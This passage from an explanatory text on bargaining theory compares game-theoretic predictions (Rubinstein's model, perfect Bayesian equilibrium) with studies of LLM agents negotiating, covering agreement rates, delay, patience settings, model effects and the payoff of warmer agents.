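Longer negotiations test the prediction about delay. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a buyer with private information about demand bargained with a seller over a quantity and a payment. Private information can cause some delay even in equilibrium, because a seller may learn about the buyer from a refusal. The benchmark was a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which extends subgame perfection to games with private information by requiring players to update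 their beliefs by Bayes' rule. It predicted an average of 1.25 rounds.

The models reached a deal 98.9 per cent of the time but took 2.98 rounds on average, and they lost between 21 and 34 per cent of the available gains through the extra delay. Equilibrium therefore predicted whether they would agree much better than it predicted when. The level of patience assigned in the prompt had the strongest influence on how the agents divided the gains, as Rubinstein's model would suggest. But in Rubinstein's model a more patient agent always does better, whereas here the best setting depended on the agent's role and on which AI model was used.

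The choice of model also matters in other ways that the theory leaves out. In the same experiments, the company that made a model was a better predictor of which side gained than the model's general ability. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), in which Claude agents traded books for the company's employees, found that changing the model affected an agent's negotiating results more than changing its instructions. Yale researchers have compared five leading models in 15,000 simulated negotiations, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), but the university's December announcement named neither the models nor the winner.

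*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun et al., 2025) reports a competition in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Across more than 180,000 negotiations, warmer agents tended to get better results. In Rubinstein's model, warmth would gain a player nothing, because a friendly message doesn't change the sum to be divided or how much the players lose by waiting.
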